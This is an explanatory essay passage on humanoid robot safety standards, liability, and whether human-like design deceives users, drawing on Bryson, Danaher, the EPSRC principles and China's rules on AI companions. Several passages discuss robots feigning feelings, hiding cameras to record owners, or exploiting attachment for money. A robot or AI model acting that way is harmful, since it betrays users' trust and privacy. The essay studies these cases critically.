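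The simplest protection is to keep people away from the robot. In an unsigned reply to Brooks, someone who appears to work for Agility said that factories already accept work cells, which physically separate robots from staff, and that a humanoid needs no special treatment there in the short term. The writer called 24 months a conservative estimate of the time needed before Agility's Digit robot could safely leave its cell in an industrial setting. Brooks was skeptical of calling any future timeline conservative.

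A robot's safety record in work cells is weak evidence of how safe it would be in a home. Even if Digit had injured nobody in its 65,000 hours at customers' sites, its true injury rate could plausibly be as high as one in about 22,000 hours. At that rate, 10,000 household robots each working four hours a day would cause nearly two injuries a day. Household robots would also work next to people, while Digit worked apart from them.

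### Standards written for other machines

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes safety standards for several kinds of robot, but a walking humanoid falls between them. The British standards body described the gap when it published a proposal for a new standard. BSI listed three existing ones and what each leaves out:

| Standard | What it covers | Where it falls short |
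|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218 | Industrial robots and their installation | The risks of a robot that moves around |
| ISO 3691-4 | Driverless industrial trucks | Robots that have to balance |
| ISO 13482 | Service robots | Industrial workplaces |

The newest version of the first standard (ISO, 2025) also excludes consumer products and places open to the public. A separate draft for industrial mobile robots doesn't cover robots that have to balance, which ISO leaves to another project.

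That project, ISO 25785-1, covers industrial robots with what ISO calls "actively controlled stability", which need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. That term describes the hazard better than "humanoid" does, since it includes four-legged robots and machines that balance on wheels but excludes a humanoid on a stable base. The standard is meant to address all significant hazards in both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. A second part will cover how to install the robots for particular jobs.

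In June 2025 the document was a working draft at ISO. By June 2026 it had become a committee draft, and national standards bodies were reviewing it. A committee draft normally has to pass a wider vote before publication.

Even when finished, the standard won't cover NEO in a customer's home. It applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, and it leaves out any robot whose speed and direction are solely under an operator's control. For household robots, ISO points to other standards, such as ISO 13482, which was first published in 2014, long before companies offered walking humanoids to households.

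An IEEE study group on humanoids reported in 2025 that standards need work in three areas: how to classify the robots, how to measure their stability, and how they should interact with people. Stability may be the most urgent. Without an agreed test, one maker can report that its robot survived a shove and another that its robot walked across gravel, and a buyer can't tell which is less likely to fall on someone. A useful test would record how hard the push was, where it landed, what the robot was carrying, and how far its limbs reached as it recovered or fell.

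The European Union's new Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. It requires an outside body to assess certain machine-learning systems that perform safety functions and whose behaviour can change as they learn. These could include software that slows a robot's arm when it detects a person. Makers must also protect safety controls against tampering, which matters because security researchers have found weaknesses in commercial humanoids that could let an outsider take control of them. But the regulation exempts many household appliances that other EU laws cover, so its effect on home humanoids may depend on how the authorities classify them.

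DIN, the German standards body, lists ISO 25785-1 as a planned European standard as well, with work beginning in January 2026. If the EU formally recognises it under the regulation, makers that follow it will be able to show more easily that their robots meet the matching legal requirements. The standard would have to be finished unusually quickly to be ready when the regulation takes effect.

The product-liability lawyer writing in Mondaq sees no coherent set of US rules for home humanoids. Someone injured by a robot could still sue the maker for an unreasonably dangerous design, bad construction, or failure to warn buyers about the robot's limits. The lawyer expects design claims to be difficult because the robot's neural network may keep changing after the sale. This is less of a problem if the network changes only through software updates, because the maker can keep a copy of every version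 and a log of which one was running.

The lawyer expects failure to warn to be the easiest of these claims to bring. A maker would have to tell buyers when its robot might topple or grip too hard, and whether the robot can reliably distinguish a child from an adult. To write an honest warning, the company would need the kind of impact tests and incident records that Gruendel says he tried to introduce at Figure.

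## The British Principles of Robotics and the objection that human shape deceives

Some critics think that a robot's human shape misleads people however carefully the maker words its warnings. For example, a manual may warn an owner that her robot doesn't reliably recognise children, but she may stop believing the warning if the robot turns its head towards her son and greets him by name. A group of British academics and their colleagues had a similar worry in 2010, when few people had encountered a robot, and wrote a rule about it.

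### Five rules for the people behind the robot

In September 2010 two British research councils, one for engineering and physical sciences (EPSRC) and one for the arts and humanities (AHRC), held a joint retreat on robotics. Fourteen people from fields including robotics, law, philosophy and theatre put their names to five rules. The EPSRC published them online in 2011, and Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2017), in *Principles of robotics*, reprinted them unchanged. In brief:

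1. Nobody should design a robot solely or mainly to kill or harm people, except for national security.
2. Humans are responsible for what robots do, and should design and operate them to comply with the law, including the law on privacy.
3. Robots are products, and their makers should ensure that they are safe and secure.
4. Robots are manufactured artefacts. Nobody should design them deceptively to exploit vulnerable users, and their machine nature should be transparent.
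5. It should be possible to find out who is legally responsible for any robot.

Unlike Asimov, who addressed his laws to robots, the British group addressed its rules to designers, sellers and users, because it regarded robots as tools, which can't be guilty of anything. For the fifth rule, the group suggested a public register of robots, like the one for cars, so that an injured person would know whom to hold responsible.

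The fourth rule took much debate to word. Bryson (2016), in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics*, recalls striking agreement among the academics that the greatest moral hazard of robots was their charisma and people's eagerness to invest their own identity in machines.

The rule allows some illusions. Boden and colleagues think robot toys could comfort people who can't keep a pet, and that seeming intelligent is sometimes even desirable in a robot. They object to a manufacturer then claiming, for example, that the toy has needs that its attached owner must spend more money to meet. As a remedy, they propose that anyone who owns or meets a robot should be able to "lift the curtain", as Dorothy's companions do in *The Wizard of Oz*, and find out what it really is. They wonder whether every robot should carry a visible bar code, or whether owners should be able to look up its functions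 in a database.

The rule circulates in three wordings that forbid different things. The semi-legal one, summarised above, is about deceptive design. A version for the general public says that nobody should use "the illusion of emotions and intent" to exploit vulnerable users. A third, which History of Information's *Ethical principles for Designers, Builders and Users of Robots* reproduces, objects to exploiting them "by evoking an emotional response or dependency". Suppose a lonely man knows that his companion robot is a machine but can't bear to lose it, and the company doubles his monthly fee. The first two wordings may not protect him, because nobody has deceived him and he has no illusions about the robot, but the third does.

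None of the wordings mentions human shape. The fourth rule applies equally to a furry toy seal, so the case against humanoids needs further argument.

### The argument against a human shape

It can be put like this:

1. A human-like face, voice and way of moving lead people to credit a robot with feelings, understanding and loyalty.
2. Today's robots lack these, or have much less of them than they appear to.
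3. People who believe otherwise will trust the robot with things it can't do, give it affection it can't return, and blame it for what its makers or owners did.
4. Designers can foresee this, and a plainer machine could often do the same work.
5. So they should avoid a human shape unless it brings a benefit large enough to justify the harm.

The first step has experimental support. In *Feeling Robots and Human Zombies* (2012), the psychologists Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner showed people the same robot either from the front, with its human-like face visible, or from behind, with its wiring exposed. Those who saw the face thought the robot more capable of feeling and found it more unnerving.

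Joanna Bryson encountered this tendency while working on a humanoid robot in the mid-1990s. In *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010), she recalls that well-educated colleagues volunteered, as soon as they saw or even heard about the robot, that unplugging it would be unethical, although it did not work at all at the time.

Bryson uses "slaves" to mean servants that people own. She argues that servants are useful if nobody is dehumanised, that a robot can be a servant without being a person, that it is right for people to own robots, and that it would be wrong to let people think their robots are persons. She advises against human-like robots where they can be avoided.

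The harms fall under the three headings in the argument's third step, and those from misplaced trust are the most physical. A parent who thinks a robot understands children may leave it in charge of a child, but the robot would have to tell a child fetching scissors for a craft project from one about to poke them into a toaster. No programmer can anticipate every such case.

Bryson argues that people have limited attention for relationships, so misplaced affection for a machine leaves them less for each other. A robot is also less risky company than a person, since its owner can delete embarrassing events from its memory. Bryson concedes that isolated old people are healthier with a dog, and that becoming too attached to a robot might do some people more good than harm. The harm therefore depends on what the robot replaces. An old man probably benefits from a robot's company if nobody was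 going to visit him, but he loses out if his daughter stops visiting because he seems content.

Misplaced responsibility benefits whoever would otherwise take the blame. If a household robot drops a pan of hot oil and apologises in a sad voice, the owner may forgive it and never ask whether the company tested its grip. Bryson's own example is an unstaffed railway station, where nobody is present to apologise or send a taxi when a train fails to stop at six on a Sunday morning. This shows that automation can remove responsibility, but it is weak evidence that a human shape can too, because the station doesn't look human.

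Bryson's definition of a robot includes a digital assistant that listens and talks. Much of the chapter is therefore an argument against treating any machine as a person, a mistake people can also make with a talking phone. The argument against human shape in particular depends on how much more likely the shape makes that mistake.

Some philosophers reject the word "deception" here, because the makers of a robot seal don't intend anyone to think it is a real seal. Other ethicists answer that people can be deceived without anyone intending it. For example, care homes give ordinary baby dolls to people with dementia. Some of them believe the doll is a real baby, try to feed it and give up their beds for it, though the toymaker intended none of this. Intention matters more for deciding whom to punish, but the second view is more useful to designers, because an owner who trusts a robot too much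 is in the same danger whatever the company intended.

### Danaher's reply: three kinds of deception

Danaher, in *Robot Betrayal*, thinks the critics have run different things together. The article distinguishes three kinds of robotic deception by what the misleading signal is about:

| Kind | What the robot's signal does | Example | Danaher's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| External state | Misleads about the world | A medical robot exaggerates an illness to sell treatment | As wrong as when a person does it |
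| Superficial state | Suggests an ability or feeling the robot lacks | A robot acts as though it is fond of its owner | Usually not deception at all |
| Hidden state | Conceals an ability the robot has | A robot turns its eyes away while another camera films | The most serious, and often a betrayal |

The second entry is surprising, since critics of humanoids mostly complain about superficial signals. Danaher defends it with a theory called ethical behaviourism. Nobody can observe another person's feelings directly, so a woman judges whether her partner loves her by what he says and does. If that is good enough evidence about him, it should be good enough about a robot. The theory is about what people are justified in believing for ethical purposes, and leaves open what feelings are. It also requires the behaviour to be consistent and reasonably complete, so painted eyes are no reason to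 think a robot can see.

The weakness of this reply is that the same behaviour can be good evidence in one case and poor evidence in another. By Bayes' rule, seeing some behaviour B should change the odds that someone cares as follows:

odds after = odds before × P(B | cares) / P(B | doesn't care)

Suppose a friend would visit you in hospital 80% of the time if he cared about you and 10% of the time if he didn't. His visit multiplies the odds that he cares by eight. Now suppose a company has programmed a robot to ask about your health every evening. It will ask whether or not it has feelings, so both probabilities are close to 100% and the question barely changes the odds that it has them. A dog's whimper is better evidence of feeling than a robot's because nobody designed the dog to whimper.

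Danaher could answer that a scripted robot will reveal that it is scripted over months of varied behaviour, and that if it never does, we should err on the side of including it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett has argued that it is safer to be generous, because slighting a being with feelings would be a terrible mistake. Bryson replies that generosity also harms people, who lose the time and money spent on robots. The disagreement is partly about which error is worse. At present there is so little evidence that household robots have feelings, and companies have such a strong interest in suggesting that they do, that Bryson's worry seems more pressing.

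Danaher's account of hidden state deception is more convincing. It uses the philosopher Avishai Margalit's distinction between thin relations, such as contracts, and thick ones, such as friendships, which rest on a shared history and carry duties of loyalty. A robot sold as a companion encourages its owner to form a thick relation with it. If it then secretly records her for an advertiser, it betrays her, which is worse than a website tracking her.

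Danaher adds that critics who call all such friendships fake can't explain why the spying is so bad, but they can explain it as an abuse of trust. A swindler who pretends to be a widow's friend wrongs her more than a burglar does, because he uses her trust against her. The designers of a spying companion do the same to its user, so one can share Danaher's alarm about hidden cameras without accepting that the robot was ever a friend.

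Some evidence on public opinion fits part of this ranking. AIhub's *Will humans accept robots that can lie* (2024) describes a study in which 498 people judged stories about robots at work. A medical robot lied to a woman with Alzheimer's disease to spare her grief, a cleaning robot filmed people with an undisclosed camera, and a shop robot complained of pain it couldn't feel. Participants disapproved most of the hidden camera, as Danaher would expect. But they also disapproved more of the feigned pain than of the lie to the patient, whereas Danaher usually finds nothing wrong with superficial signals. People's reactions to short stories don't settle an ethical question, but they suggest that a company will annoy customers if they discover it programmed its robot to feign pain.

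### Can people enjoy the illusion knowingly?

Another reply is that a robot's human shape doesn't have to fool anyone. Coeckelbergh (2017), in *How to describe and evaluate “deception” phenomena*, compares technological illusions to stage magic. The magician and the audience create the illusion together, and the audience can enjoy it while knowing it is a trick and trying to work out how it is done. Likewise, an owner may say good night to her robot without believing it sleeps.

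This is a good defence of most adults' dealings with most robots. It is weaker for small children and people with dementia, whom the fourth rule was written to protect, because they may not know that there is a trick. A magic show also ends after an hour or two, whereas a robot may stay much longer and ask people for medical decisions or access to the bathroom. Even healthy adults can forget that they are watching an illusion, as visitors to the Philip K. Dick robot did.

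Bryson argues that people can safely pretend an object understands them when those around them know it doesn't. Someone who talks to plants, for example, has neighbours and relatives who know that plants don't understand, and this helps the talker keep it in mind. The safeguard works only while most people are sure about what the object understands. A humanoid with a current language model can discuss its owner's divorce sensibly, and her neighbours may be no surer than she is about how much it understands.

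### Do human-like cues make robots easier to use?

For designers, the most important reply is that social cues are useful. Danaher reports that Luisa Damiano and Paul Dumouchel think emotional expressions mainly help people coordinate. A worried look makes someone slow down before they have formed any theory about the other person's mind. If a robot's worried look has the same effect, it has served its purpose without requiring a false belief. Visitors to Kismet took turns with it in roughly this way.

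If they are right, human-like robots should be better to work with. In *A Meta-Analysis on the Effectiveness of Anthropomorphism in Human-Robot Interaction* (2021), Eileen Roesler, Dietrich Manzey and Linda Onnasch pooled 187 effect sizes from 78 studies with about 6,000 participants. Overall, human-like features had a medium-sized positive effect, which by the usual convention means about half a standard deviation. With an effect of that size, the average person in the human-like condition would score higher than about 69% of people in the plain one.

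However, most of those results concern how people perceived the robot. Roesler and colleagues found no positive effect on the narrower outcomes of perceived safety, empathy or task performance. The benefit was consistent for robots in social roles and unreliable elsewhere. So human-like cues make people like a robot better, which is useful in a companion or a receptionist. The evidence doesn't show that these cues help people get work done with the robot, and work is what companies promise from household and factory humanoids. A robot that people like better but that doesn't help them perform better is also close to what the critics fear.

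In 1970 the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed that people like robots more as the robots become more human-like, until the likeness is nearly complete. At that point, he thought, liking drops sharply, and it recovers only for something almost indistinguishable from a healthy person. He called this drop the uncanny valley and thought that movement made it deeper. He advised designers to aim for a moderate likeness.

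Early tests with artificially blended pictures gave inconsistent results, but *Navigating a Social World with Robot Partners* (2016), by Maya Mathur and David Reichling, used 80 faces of real robots and found a valley in how much people liked them. The valley also appeared in an investment game that tested how far people trusted each robot. This unease may protect people from the most lifelike machines by making them wary of a face that is nearly right. It doesn't protect them from a robot that follows Mori's advice, because a simple head on a soft body is on the likeable side of the valley. Most household humanoids are designed to be on that side.

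One experiment suggests that human shape adds only a little to misplaced trust. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Colin Holbrook and colleagues had people identify enemies and civilians in rapidly shown images and decide whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed with their choices at random. When it disagreed, people reversed their decisions most of the time, and their accuracy fell substantially. It made no difference whether the human-like robot was in the room or on a screen. People trusted the most human-like of several virtual robots only modestly more than the least human-like.

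The study was a simulation with unfamiliar images, so people had little other information to rely on. Still, the result suggests that human shape does not cause most overtrust. A plain machine that gives confident advice would mislead people nearly as often, and replacing NEO's head with a box would not remove the need to tell owners what the robot can't do.

### China's rules on human-like AI

China has turned part of the fourth rule into law. Its *Interim Measures* on human-like AI interaction services, issued by the internet regulator and four other government bodies, came into force on 15 July 2026. They apply to services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication to provide continuing emotional interaction. 香港中通社's *中國施行AI擬人互動服務管理辦法* (2026) reports that providers may not aim to replace users' social lives, control their minds or make them dependent.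 Providers must tell users that they are dealing with AI. If a user shows signs of dependence, the provider must remind them conspicuously, for example with a pop-up message.

The rules also require a reminder after two hours of continuous use, according to Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026). EFE's *China endurece la regulación de servicios de IA* adds that providers may not offer minors virtual relatives or partners, or use emotional manipulation to push anyone into unreasonable decisions. The ban on manipulation would probably protect the lonely man whose fee doubled, if the company used the robot's displays of affection to persuade him to pay.

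It is less clear whether the rules apply to robots. The definition in the published reports covers emotional care, companionship and support through text, pictures, sound, video and similar means, and doesn't mention bodies. A draft from December 2025, 国家互联网信息办公室's *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)* (2025), covered "products or services", but the final version covers only services. This could mean that the duties fall on the company that runs the conversation and not on the company that builds the robot, where these are different. 董 and 汪 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticise the rules for leaving the central concepts and the regulated party unclear, and propose separate duties for direct and indirect providers.

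The rules are most naturally read as depending on a robot's function. A humanoid that keeps an old woman company by talking to her provides emotional interaction through sound, and having a body does not exempt it. 赛迪研究院's *人工智能终端落地加速，情感陪伴产品点亮新赛道* (2025) lists Fourier among the companies that have released humanoids mainly for companionship. A robot that only folds laundry would be outside the rules, since they exclude work assistants and customer service where there is no continuing emotional interaction. Whether they cover a robot like NEO, which does chores and also chats, would depend on how it chats. Physical dangers come under other documents. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026) points to a separate system of standards for humanoids, which the industry ministry published in the same period.

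The duties fit a phone better than a robot. Two hours of continuous use is easy to measure in an app but harder to measure in a robot, which may be in the room all day and speak for only ten minutes. A robot without a screen can't show a pop-up, so it would have to say aloud that it is a machine, in the same warm voice that made its owner forget it was one. *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* (郭, 2026) reports that the rules also encourage companies to develop services for child care and for keeping older people company. A psychologist quoted by Xinhua considers children and older people the most likely to become attached.

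### Looking human while showing the machine

A humanoid can easily show that it is a machine. Nobody who sees NEO in its knitted suit mistakes it for a person. Only a robot with realistic skin, such as Sophia, might briefly pass for one.

But if the fourth rule is to protect anyone, "machine nature" has to mean more than being made of metal and plastic. An owner also needs to know what the robot can do, whether anyone else is watching or controlling it, and whether there is any reason to think it feels what it expresses. A human shape can mislead the owner about all of these even when the metal and plastic are in plain view.

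Designers can correct some false impressions without changing the robot's shape. If a robot has a camera in its palm, a light beside the lens can show when the camera is recording. When the robot turns its head away, its software can switch off the other cameras or announce that they are still on. Bryson wants owners to have access to the robot's program as well as its social side, so that they come to see it less as a person. But the experiments with R5, whose decisions appeared on a screen, suggest that information about a machine doesn't automatically make it seem less like a mind.

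Feelings are the harder case, but a designer can choose whether a robot appears to have them. Arms and hands are useful for loading a dishwasher whether or not the robot acts sad when its owner leaves. If a company keeps the arms and leaves out the simulated emotion, the argument against human shape loses most of its force. Not every company can do this. Goertzel's plan for robots like Sophia relied on people bonding with them, and a companion robot that constantly undermined that bond would have failed at its job. For such robots, encouraging attachment conflicts with avoiding deception, and the best a maker can do is ensure that it never profits from people's confusion about the robot's feelings.

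Bryson suggests a better test of these designs than asking owners whether they know that their robot is a machine, since almost all of them will say yes. Bryson argues that nobody should hesitate over whether to save a person or a robot from a burning building, and that builders should make this choice easy by mass-producing the body and continuously backing up the robot's memory somewhere else. An owner who knows about the backup has no reason to go back in for the robot, so if the owner would go back anyway, the robot's machine nature is not transparent enough.
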